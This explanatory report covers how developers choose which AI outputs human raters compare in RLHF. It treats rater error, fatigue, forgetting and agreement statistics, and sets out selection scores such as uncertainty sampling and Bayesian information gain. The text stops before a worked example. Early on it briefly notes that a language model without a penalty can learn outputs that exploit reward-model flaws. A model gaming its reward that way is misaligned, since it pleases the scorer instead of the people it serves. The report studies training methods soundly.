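# Choosing which AI outputs people should rate when raters err, tire and forget

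## Comparisons, raters and the labelling budget

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Such a model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, then learns to follow instructions from examples of good answers. These two steps leave gaps, because tone, tact and harmlessness rarely come down to one correct answer and good examples are slow and expensive to write. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the field, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So the developer shows a person a prompt with two outputs and asks which is better. The person is called a rater (or an annotator, labeller,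 teacher or oracle elsewhere in the literature), the question is a comparison, and the recorded answer is a label.

People can rate only a tiny share of what a language model might write. Developers therefore use the labels to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each output a score predicting how highly people would rate it as a response to the prompt. They then train the language model to produce outputs with high scores, with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. Without the penalty, it can learn to produce outputs that exploit flaws in the reward model. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, most often with direct preference optimisation. Liu and colleagues show that this approach relies on the same assumption about how raters choose, so bad labels are a problem there too.

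### One labelling round

A round starts with a set of prompts, and the current language model writes several outputs for each. If it writes four, each prompt has six possible pairs to compare, so 10,000 prompts yield 60,000 pairs. A developer who can pay for only 5,000 judgements has to leave out eleven of every twelve pairs, and the rest of this report is about how to choose which ones to keep.

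Liu and colleagues give an example of a rater's judgement from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered that, as of its last update, the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and advised checking a recent source because political positions change. The rater preferred the second answer, and only that preference, one bit of information, goes into the dataset.

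Next the developer retrains the reward model on the enlarged dataset, trains the language model against the new scores, and has it write fresh outputs for the next round. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a loop of generating questions, collecting answers, refitting the reward model and training the language model. The questions change each round because the language model's outputs change. Comparing two outputs that the current model would never produce may make the reward model more accurate on outputs that no longer matter. The survey covers only methods in which training continues without waiting for the rater. This makes the loop practical, but answers can arrive after the reward model has changed.

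### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from one-bit answers to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. The chance that a rater prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores, d = score of A − score of B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), gives the probability that the rater picks the higher-scoring output when the scores differ by d. For a difference of 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 / 1.37 gives 0.73, so the rater picks the higher-scoring output 73% of the time. The probability is 50% for a difference of 0, 88% for 2 and 95% for 3. Adding the same amount to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the scores have meaning only relative to each other.

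Training uses the formula in reverse, to find the scores that make the recorded answers as probable as possible. Suppose the reward model scores one output 1 point higher than the other, which gives it a 0.73 probability of being chosen. If the rater chooses that output, the label pushes the scores further apart with a force proportional to 1 − 0.73, or 0.27. If the rater chooses the other output, the label pushes the scores together with a force proportional to 0.73, nearly three times as strong. At a difference of 3 points, the ratio is about twenty to one. A surprising answer is therefore very useful when it is right, but when it is a rater's mistake, it affects the scores more than the correct answer would have.

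Kaufmann and colleagues derive the logistic formula by modelling how a rater chooses. Each output has some worth to the rater, who perceives it with a random disturbance added and picks whichever output seems better. If the disturbances are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the result is the logistic formula. So the Bradley-Terry model already allows for raters who contradict themselves, most often on close calls. But it assumes that these contradictions don't depend on the time of day or the previous question. The basic model also gives every rater the same underlying scores, and Liu and colleagues describe variants that relax this by giving each person a reliability number.

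### What to ask, and what an answer costs

Suppose four reward models are trained on the same labels from different random starting points. For one comparison, all four predict a 50% chance that the rater picks A. For another, two predict 90% and two predict 10%. The average is 50% in both cases, but a label is more useful in the second. In the first, the predictions all indicate a near-tie, so another label will add little information. In the second, the predictions conflict, so a careful rater's answer will be evidence against two of the models. Uncertainty that more labels would remove is called model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, and most methods for choosing comparisons select those where it is high.

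Developers choose which comparisons to send to raters by computing a selection score for each candidate from what the reward model has learned so far, then sending the top-ranked ones. Researchers call the scoring rule an acquisition function, and they call choosing comparisons this way, rather than at random, active selection. The score is usually based on the model's uncertainty, but it can also take into account how easy the question is for a person or how much it overlaps with others in the same batch.

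The budget is the fixed number of judgements, or hours of rater time, that the developer can pay for. Kaufmann and colleagues report datasets ranging from tens of labels in small studies to millions in the largest. The number of labels raters can produce in a given time depends on how long each comparison takes. In 500 hours, they can produce 10,000 labels at three minutes per comparison, but only 5,000 at six minutes. A selection score that favours difficult comparisons can therefore appear to get more from each label than random selection does, yet use up the hours faster.

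It is also unclear how long a rater should spend on each choice. More time to reflect means less data, and whether this helps or hurts training overall is an open problem in *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that researches AI risks. According to AISI, the best policy is to decide quickly on very easy choices and also on very hard ones, where extra thought gains little. The agenda also lists as an open question whether people do this when judging AI outputs.

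### Where human judgements remain in 2026

Human comparisons are now one training signal among several. An AI rater, meaning a language model that picks the better of two outputs, costs far less than a person. In Constitutional AI, an influential early use of AI raters, the rater follows a written list of principles. Liu and colleagues cite results in which AI feedback matched human feedback on summarisation and dialogue. They also warn that an AI rater's biases carry over into any model trained on its labels, and note that many systems keep some human supervision for this reason.

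For mathematics and programming, developers can often do without raters of either kind, because a program can check the final answer or run the code and return a 1 or a 0. This works only where correctness is checkable, so it leaves out helpfulness, safety, tone and style. Liu and colleagues conclude that such rewards complement human feedback rather than replace it. Their survey covers published methods, not companies' internal training practices, but AISI's view is similar. According to its *Learning Theory* agenda, most AI companies attempt to make their language models safe by fine-tuning them on human preferences. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues for a 2026 workshop, also describes learning from human preference ratings as typical of modern systems.

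When automatic checks and AI raters take the clear cases, the comparisons left for people will probably be slow to judge and open to dispute, so each human judgement will matter more. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, find that alignment training involves human judgement at every stage, from curating data to auditing finished systems. They name "limited attention and throughput" as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision. AI systems produce more and more behaviour for people to check, but people don't read any faster. Limited attention also affects the quality of judgements. AISI lists it among the causes of systematic error, which skews ratings in one direction, so averaging more labels does not remove it.

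### Four faults in a label

Even if the developer's written guidelines tell raters to prefer an answer that admits it may be out of date, the label for the earlier question about the South African president could still go wrong in four ways.

A rater might misread a name or click the wrong button. Such random errors can occur in any comparison, and one error doesn't change the chance that the next label is wrong.

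Near the end of a long session, a rater might stop reading longer answers to the end and pick the short one. When raters tire, their chance of error depends on how long they have worked. Kaufmann and colleagues list fatigue and boredom among the reasons a rater's effort varies over a sequence of questions, and note that question order can therefore affect the answers.

A third rater is fresh and attentive, but learned the guideline about outdated answers three weeks ago and has not seen a case since. This rater's errors come from forgetting, so the chance of error depends on what the rater has seen and when. A reminder would help, but a break would not. Without a reminder, the rater is likely to repeat the error on every comparison of the same kind.

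Unlike the other problems, delay makes a label less useful without affecting the rater's judgement. The rater answers correctly, but the answer arrives after the reward model has retrained on other labels or the language model has started producing different outputs.

Much of the research on fatigue and memory comes from people judging search results or sorting texts into categories, so applying it to comparisons of AI outputs is partly inference. Some surprising labels are also not errors. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024), a qualitative analysis of unreliable human feedback, separates clear mistakes from other sources of unreliability, such as missing context and differing criteria. Some raters prefer a direct answer to a question while others want the model to ask for more background first, and neither group is wrong. From here on, the error rate covers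 only cases where a rater records the opposite of the judgement they would give when careful and rested.

### What a constant error rate gets wrong

Experiments on active selection often replace people with simulated raters, which are programs that label outputs and make errors on purpose. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences over short clips of behaviour, includes a simulated rater whose answer flips with probability ε, which stays the same however many questions the rater has answered. *RIME* (2024), which presents a training method meant to withstand bad labels, uses the same design. *B-Pref* also has other imperfect raters, such as one that skips questions and one that gives too much weight to the end of a clip.

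That assumption is convenient because its effect is regular. If a careful rater would prefer A with probability p, the recorded labels favour A with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)p. Each probability's distance from one half shrinks by the same proportion, so the outputs stay in the same order as long as ε is below one half. A developer who knows ε can undo the shrinkage.

Correcting labels with a single average error rate gives the wrong result when raters tire. Suppose a rater errs 4% of the time in the first half of a session and 16% in the second, for an average of 10%, and that careful raters would prefer A to B 90% of the time, a score difference of 2.2. Early labels will favour A 86.8% of the time and late ones 77.2%. A method that corrects both with the 10% average will estimate the preference for A at 96% from the early labels and 84% from the late ones, or score differences of 3.2 and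 1.7, even though the outputs and people's preferences haven't changed. If the difficult comparisons also tend to come late, the method can't distinguish rater fatigue from a close comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues call for more research on how a rater's reliability varies with fatigue and question order.

When a rater forgets a guideline, their errors are no longer independent. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate of 10%, three wrong answers in a row would have a probability of one in a thousand, so three labels that agree would be strong evidence. But a rater who has forgotten a guideline is likely to give three wrong answers in a row on comparisons that depend on it. Active selection can then make the errors harder to detect. As the reward model fits the consistently wrong labels, its uncertainty about such comparisons falls, which lowers their selection scores,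 and the developer stops asking the questions that would have exposed the problem.

The error rate ε doesn't account for delay. Suppose a developer sends out 200 comparisons on Monday because their selection scores are high that day, and all 200 answers come back correct on Thursday. If the reward model has meanwhile learned the same thing from other labels, the answers add little but still use their full share of the labelling budget. If a method can adjust only its error rate, its only response is to give late answers less weight, which discounts correct labels and recovers none of the hours spent on them.

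## How reliable a single preference judgement is

Developers can't observe a rater's error rate directly, because nobody knows what the rater would have chosen when careful and rested. Instead, they measure how often two raters pick the same output, or how often one rater picks the same output when shown the same pair again. Raters choosing at random between two outputs would agree 50% of the time.

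### Agreement between raters

Some of the first detailed figures on rater agreement come from OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), for which raters compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Raters agreed with each other 72% of the time. On comparisons that the researchers also judged, the researchers agreed with raters 77% of the time and with each other 73%, a difference within the margin of error. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when the same trained model had written both summaries and about 80% when a person had written one of them. Their agreement rose to about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons with each other.

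OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported 72.6% agreement among the raters who labelled the training data for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. A second group, hired from the same vendors without a screening test, reached 77.3%. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Anthropic had judged the crowdworkers mainly on how well they wrote, and did not filter them on agreement. Several later studies reuse the dataset these crowdworkers labelled.

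Carefully chosen raters still often disagree. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, used 16 raters with university degrees who had passed a qualification test on easy comparisons. They spent about three minutes on each judgement, but their average agreement was only 67.0%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across task categories.

Newer figures cover much the same range. Human raters agreed nearly 80% of the time on 300 comparisons in *TaP* (2025). In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) collected new judgements on 1,000 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset, which matched the original labels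 59% of the time. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found a match of 56.1% with the same dataset, not far above chance.

Many papers instead report agreement corrected for chance, using measures such as kappa or alpha, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. When both options are equally popular, kappa is 2a − 1, where a is the share of agreement, so the experts' 71.4% becomes 0.43. In the study by de Langis and colleagues, which had three raters per comparison, alpha was 0.25.

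Pooled judgements can look far more reliable than single ones. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertising in AI responses, repeatedly split its judgements into random halves and estimated preferences from each half. The estimates had a reliability of 0.975 when the advertising was labelled and 0.966 when it wasn't. Random errors largely cancel in averages over many judgements, so a dataset can give stable overall results even if many of the individual judgements would change if people were asked again. Active selection depends on individual judgements because it often collects only one for each comparison.

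### Agreement of raters with themselves

When two people disagree, they may simply want different things. Asking the same person twice rules out that explanation, but few preference studies do it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did, in a study of whether people like AI answers that draw on stored facts about them. Participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT histories. For each question, a language model wrote one answer using the person's stored information and one without it, and the participant compared the two on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

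Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same comparisons again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 (68.0%). They chose the same answer in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called it much better, and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better. The researchers considered the "slightly better" judgements too unstable and tested their reward models only on the "much better" ones.

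With only 75 repeats, the 68.0% consistency rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 77%, and the true interval is wider because each person contributed several judgements. The gap between strong and slight preferences could also be chance. Some of the 24 changed judgements may have moved to the scale's middle option, "about the same", rather than to the other side. Still, these changes occurred even though participants were judging answers to their own questions and the researchers had picked pairs that differed in substance.

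Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, measured how often raters agreed with each other and with themselves. They gave 720 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset to 33 raters on a graduate computer science course. Each rater judged the same outputs twice, at different times, once by scoring each output from 1 to 5 and once by choosing A, B or neither. Two raters agreed 59% of the time when choosing, and 54% of the time when Dsouza and Kovatchev inferred preferences from the scores. A single rater's choice matched the preference inferred from their own scores 60% of the time.

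On that measure, raters matched their own judgement in the other format about as often as they matched another person's judgement in the same format. The gap is clearer in weighted kappa, which penalises a conflict between A and B more than one between A and neither. It was 0.50 for the same rater across formats, against 0.40 and 0.38 for different raters. Part of the inconsistency must come from the change of format, so the 60% doesn't measure retest reliability alone.

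Few comparisons were ambiguous in both formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called a comparison ambiguous when its two raters differed by at least three points, and the sets of ambiguous comparisons from the two formats overlapped by only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. So a developer who sets aside ambiguous items after a scoring exercise may set aside the wrong ones for a comparison exercise.

Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that choosing between outputs is more reliable than scoring them, but *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgements, found that choosing was more reliable. Each expert's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when experts compared items, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they scored them one at a time. Comparisons avoid the problem of experts using the scoring scale very differently, which they did in this study, with average scores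 from 2.30 to 3.65.

Reliability also depends on the question raters are asked. Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) judged how similar two responses were, then saw some pairs again much later in reversed order. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. Staying within one point is easier than picking the same response twice, but similarity is also a narrower question than which response is better.

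### Converting agreement into an error rate

Suppose every comparison has one right answer, and each judgement is wrong with probability e. Two judgements agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

a = (1 − e)² + e²

Solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

For the three-day retest, a is 0.68, so 2a − 1 is 0.36, its square root is 0.6 and the error rate e is 0.2. This is lower than the 32% rate of disagreement because the two answers disagree when either one is wrong and the other is right.

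| Source | Judgements compared | Agreement | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Rater and rater | 72% | 17% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Raters who labelled training data | 72.6% | 16% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Separate group of raters | 77.3% | 13% |
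| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researcher and crowdworker | 63% | 25% |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Expert and expert | 71.4% | 17% |
| de Langis and colleagues | New rater and original label | 59% | 29% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Same rater after three days | 68.0% | 20% |
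| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Same rater, first choice "much better" | 73.9% | 15% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Same rater, first choice "slightly better" | 58.6% | 29% |

The sampling error carries over. An interval of 57% to 77% for the retest corresponds to error rates between about 31% and 13%.

If experts err independently 17% of the time, as the conversion implies, a model that always found the right answer would match a single expert's label 83% of the time. Two experts agree less often, 71.4% of the time, because both of them make errors. The study of research reports treats that 71.4% as a practical ceiling for any model trained on the experts' labels, which is a common misreading.

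### Where the conversion breaks down

The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent. If raters share a bad habit, they will agree on wrong answers and the formula will overestimate their accuracy. De Langis and colleagues found one such habit. Their interface blurred all the text except where the rater's mouse pointed, so they could record what each of 300 raters read. Raters skipped more words towards the ends of responses, and more in the response they rejected than in the one they chose. If an answer's only factual error is in its last sentence, two raters who stop reading early can both miss it and agree on the wrong choice.

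Pairs of raters who agreed had read almost the same share of the words (58%) as pairs who disagreed (57%). De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming doesn't necessarily harm label quality. But agreement is a poor test of label quality because it can't detect what both raters missed, and the blurred text may have changed how people read. Agreement between AI raters is also hard to interpret. In *TaP* they agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, which could mean that they were accurate or that they shared biases. In a retest, a rater who remembers the first answer may repeat its error, which makes the implied error rate too low.

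Error rates also differ between comparisons. Suppose raters are always right on 36% of comparisons and guess at random on the other 64%. They will agree on all of the first group and half of the second, so they again agree on 68% overall, but their average error rate is 32% rather than 20%. Whenever some comparisons are harder than others, the formula underestimates the average error rate.

In a near-tie, it isn't clear that the rater has made an error. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a careful rater facing a score difference of 1.4 picks the higher-scoring output 80% of the time. Asked twice, that rater gives the same answer only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), even without misreading, tiring or forgetting anything. A rater who has a firm preference on every comparison but records the wrong answer a fifth of the time would be equally consistent, so a retest can't distinguish the two. The error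 rate defined earlier excludes a careful rater's variation on close calls, so 20% may overestimate it even if the formula's other assumptions hold.

Some evidence suggests that coin-tosses between equally good outputs explain only part of the disagreement. In OpenAI's summarisation data, taking the majority of three raters' labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Extra votes would not have helped if all the disagreement came from coin-tosses. If raters and researchers had each erred independently 17% of the time, three votes would have raised agreement to about 78%, which is close to the observed figure. However, a moderate preference shared by everyone would produce the same pattern.

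Raters' behaviour while judging gives some indication of which comparisons are close. De Langis and colleagues found that about 18% of raters' readings went back and forth between the two responses, and that this was more common among raters who disagreed. Raters who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds a word against 315 for those who agreed. But rereading a section was more common among raters who agreed, perhaps because many were checking a choice they had already made. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) found that the number of times raters changed their top choice was related to how well they agreed.

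The last assumption is that the same answer is right for everyone. Suppose 70% of raters prefer direct answers and 30% want the model to ask for background first. Every rater would repeat their own answer on a retest, but two raters picked at random would agree 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the time, which the formula converts to an error rate of 30%.

### Whether labels express preferences at all

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the preference a label is meant to record often doesn't exist. They draw on six decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on (non-attitudes) or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind (constructed preferences).

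Ghafouri and colleagues studied scores from 0 to 100 rather than comparisons. In the PRISM dataset, they found 44 cases where the same person had given the same response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One rater scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?", a reply to "Hello", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, and attributed most of the other five to raters misreading the task.

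These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often. The researchers chose them because they were inconsistent, and their estimates for PRISM as a whole conflict. The main text reports that 19.9% of closely matching pairs had scores at least 15 points apart, while an appendix gives 54.9% at the same similarity threshold. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers judged that nobody could plausibly hold a preference about a greeting, then found that every inconsistency on greetings and similar exchanges was a non-attitude. A rater might also have no idea whether a greeting deserves 50 or 100 and still reliably choose it over a rude reply.

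Ghafouri and colleagues' other dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's scores for how harmful various prompts are. To identify inconsistent raters, they grouped the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and theme with at least five scores, they divided the variance of those scores by the variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random. A ratio well below 1 means the rater scored prompts on the same theme alike, while one near 1 means the theme made no difference.

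They then split raters at the median ratio. The more consistent half scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, so removing inconsistent raters raises the average harm score. According to the main text, this filtering reversed the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, on 18.6% of prompts. The appendix doesn't clearly confirm this figure. It describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed 11. Those 28 changes together would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts, but then removing the inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of verdicts. The 17 changes alone would be 18.6% of about 91 prompts.

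Another weakness of the ratio is that it compares scores for different prompts, not repeated scores for the same one. Someone who scores every self-harm prompt 95 will look consistent, while someone who gives a much lower score to a question about avoiding self-harm may look inconsistent, even if they would give exactly the same scores next week. This could explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way improves a reward model. With comparisons rather than scores, OpenAI's summarisation team found that leaving out raters with poor agreement did not help.

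Wu tested whether people recognise their own choices. Fifty participants compared AI responses and then explained their decisions. Four times per participant, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected and presented it as their choice. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps. One had chosen an answer explaining that Venus is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as the planet with that name.

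Wu takes this as evidence that people construct preferences as they answer. The experiment doesn't establish that, because the swap came after the choice and participants couldn't see both responses again. They may have had a good reason for choosing and then forgotten which text they chose. Some participants who didn't report a swap still gave explanations that fit their original choice. The result does undermine the use of written explanations to check labels, since people can write convincing reasons for a choice they never made.

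Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not explain the inconsistencies, because these persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with wording and content. In their view, no statistical model of noise can make an answer informative if the person had no opinion, even if a more elaborate model might account for the inconsistencies. They accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences, and that nobody knows how much training data consists of comparisons that do not.

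Wu's experiments with deliberately reversed labels only partly support another objection, that training works well enough despite rater errors. Reversing 10% of labels at random lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But reversing the labels on the closest 30% of comparisons did far more damage than reversing those on the clearest 30%, and raters' judgements are least stable on close comparisons.

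### Error or a difference in values

Some disagreement is error, because better information reduces it. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset, agreement rates in two sets of results were 81% and 76% when people worked without AI tools, and 93% and 84% when people guided AI raters and gave them relevant examples. The gain was largest on objective tasks, where tools can check facts that a person might not know.

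Clearer instructions also raise agreement. While building *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, the researchers found that they and the raters had different ideas of what counted as a harmless response. They revised the criteria and discussed raters' questions almost daily, and agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months. The increase doesn't show whether the raters made fewer mistakes or learned to apply the researchers' definition in place of their own. The same doubt applies to the 95% agreement that OpenAI's researchers reached after discussion.

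The remaining disagreement varies by subject. The experts who compared research reports had a kappa of 0.50 on law and regulation but 0.35 on the arts. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) attributes such disagreement to people weighing values such as safety differently, and argues for modelling the spread of opinion directly. It contrasts this with older statistical methods that estimate each rater's reliability to recover a single correct label. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) likewise argues for studying experts' disagreement rather than cleaning it out of the data. Wu cites earlier work in which more than 30% of examples showed diverging preferences with systematic causes.

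If raters hold different values, the choice of raters partly determines the labels. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports large disagreement between pools of raters on individual items. Small leaderboards of AI systems can hide this disagreement. A developer could increase agreement among raters by hiring people who think alike, but the reward model would then learn the preferences of a narrower group.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that discarding every disagreement as an error erases real differences in what people value, but acknowledges that errors and real differences are still hard to tell apart in practice. Retests help only in part, because a rater who changes their answer after three days may be careless or undecided, while one who repeats it may hold a firm view or be misreading the instructions the same way each time. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful",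 which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both could pass every consistency check, so the developer would have to ask them what they think the word means.

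## Scoring which comparison to ask about

To choose the next comparisons, a developer starts with a reward model fitted to the labels so far and a pool of unlabelled pairs, such as the 60,000 in the earlier example. A selection score ranks the pairs by how much labelling each one would improve the reward model. Raters contradict each other and themselves, but the standard scores rest on the assumption that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so that the randomness in a label depends only on how close the two outputs are in quality. The case for these scores is mostly mathematical, and researchers have tested them mainly on stored labels or labels from another reward model, rather than on people answering in real time.

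### Uncertainty sampling

The simplest rule is to ask about the comparisons whose answers the reward model is least able to predict. If p is the predicted chance that the rater picks the first output, the selection score is the entropy of the answer, in bits:

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit at a prediction of 50%, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. It falls steadily as the prediction moves away from 50%, so ranking pairs from highest to lowest entropy gives the same order as ranking them from smallest to largest difference in predicted score. The rule needs very little compute because the reward model scores each output only once, and four scores are enough to rank all six pairs for a prompt. Other rules instead pick the pairs with the largest predicted gaps in quality.

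Uncertainty sampling can't distinguish a comparison the model has learned little about from a real near-tie. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, trace this fault to the rule's origins in statistics, where it was proposed for predicting measurements that are equally noisy everywhere. In that setting, the least certain prediction is also the one the model has learned least about. With comparisons, the noise varies and is greatest when each output has a 50% chance of being preferred, so the rule keeps choosing pairs that would split careful raters however many labels the developer bought.

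Uncertainty sampling also ignores what comparisons have in common. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) shows this with an artificial pool of 100 comparisons. Sixty had large score differences, and each depended on its own mix of features. The other 40 had small score differences and were nearly interchangeable, because the same features separated the outputs in all of them. Uncertainty sampling used its budget on those 40, which gave little information about the rest, so it did much worse than the other methods, including random selection.

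### Disagreement and information gain

To separate model uncertainty from a near-tie, the developer needs several plausible reward models instead of one. A common choice is an ensemble of K models trained on the same labels from different random starting points. If model k predicts a score difference of d_k, and the average over the ensemble is d̄, the simplest measure of disagreement is the spread of these predictions:

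disagreement = √( (1/K) Σ (d_k − d̄)² )

Information gain uses the predicted probabilities p_k instead:

information gain = h(average of p_k) − average of h(p_k)

The first term is the entropy of the pooled prediction, which is all that uncertainty sampling uses. The second is the entropy that would remain on average if the developer knew which model was right. Subtracting it removes the uncertainty that comes from raters being split.

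Suppose every plausible model predicts 50% for comparison A. The pooled prediction is then also 50%. Pooled and individual predictions all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the information gain is 1 − 1 = 0. For comparison B, suppose half the models predict 90% and half predict 10%. The pooled prediction is still 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each model's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the information gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

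Calculating how much the rater's answer reduces uncertainty about the models gives the same figure. Before the rater answers comparison B, the two halves of the ensemble are equally likely to be right, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the rater picks the first output, the odds move to 90:10 in favour of the half that predicted it, leaving 0.47 bits of uncertainty. If the rater picks the second, the odds move to 90:10 in favour of the other half, so the label removes 0.53 bits in both cases. Neither answer to comparison A changes the odds.

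Information gain can also be low when disagreement is high. Suppose half the models predict a score difference of 4 for comparison C and half predict 8. Their predictions differ almost as much as they did for B, but all of them give a probability near 1 that the rater will pick the same output.

| Comparison | Predictions of the plausible models | Entropy of the pooled prediction (bits) | Spread of score differences | Information gain (bits) |
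|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Half 90%, half 10% | 1.00 | 2.2 | 0.53 |
| C | Half 98.2%, half 99.97% | 0.08 | 2.0 | 0.01 |

Uncertainty sampling ranks A level with B, and disagreement ranks C nearly level with B. Only information gain puts B far ahead of both.

This score is the expected fall in uncertainty about the model's parameters. Computing it directly means updating the model for every candidate pair and every possible answer, or 120,000 times for 60,000 pairs. Houlsby and colleagues made the score practical by rearranging it into the difference of entropies above, which needs only predictions from the plausible models already at hand. They named the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) and showed that it works for comparing pairs as well as for sorting single items. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning*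 (2023) uses the same formula for pairwise questions and estimates the averages by sampling parameter values that fit the answers so far.

Information gain is a reliable score only if the set of plausible models is good. If every model in an ensemble has learned the same error, for example from raters who forgot a guideline, the gain will be close to zero and the developer won't notice the mistake. The score also measures only the value of the next question. Finding the best whole set of questions is computationally intractable in general, although Houlsby and colleagues cite results in which choosing one at a time does nearly as well. Finally, the score counts all information about the model equally, including information that will never affect the language model's outputs. Houlsby and colleagues give a variant that counts only information about the parameters of interest, but the developer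 has to specify them.

### The Bradley-Terry information matrix

An ensemble represents the plausible reward models by a handful of examples. If the reward model is simple enough, we can use calculus to describe all the plausible models. Suppose D numbers, called features, describe each output, and the output's score is their sum weighted by w. Let x be the features of output A minus those of output B. The score difference is then w·x, and the chance that the rater picks A is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x)). Liu and colleagues point out that fitting the weights is then ordinary logistic regression on feature differences.

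Let y be 1 if the rater picks A and 0 if the rater picks B. The log-probability of the recorded answer is

y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

When the weights change, p changes at the rate p(1 − p)x. Substituting this into the derivative of the log-probability leaves

slope = (y − p)x

This is the push that each label gives the scores during training, such as the 0.27 in the earlier example. Differentiating again gives

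curvature = −p(1 − p) x xᵀ

The outer product x xᵀ is a D-by-D table whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th feature difference times the j-th. The answer y has dropped out of the formula, so the developer can compute a comparison's contribution before asking the question. Reversing the sign and adding up the comparisons gives the information matrix:

M = Σ p(1 − p) x xᵀ

When the curvature is large, the log-probability falls quickly as the weights move away from their best values, so only weights near those values fit the labels well. With enough labels, M⁻¹ approximates the covariance of the estimated weights. The variance of the predicted score difference for any new comparison x is then xᵀM⁻¹x.

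Each comparison's contribution to the information is the product of two factors. The first is the variance of the answer, p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a predicted tie, 0.20 for a score difference of 1, and 0.045 for a difference of 3. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, liken a comparison with a large score difference to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. The second factor grows with the square of the feature difference x, so doubling every entry of x quadruples this factor.

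Suppose the features measure detail and length, and the current weights are +1 for detail and −1 for length. Take three candidate comparisons, and measure each one's information by p(1 − p) times the squared size of x:

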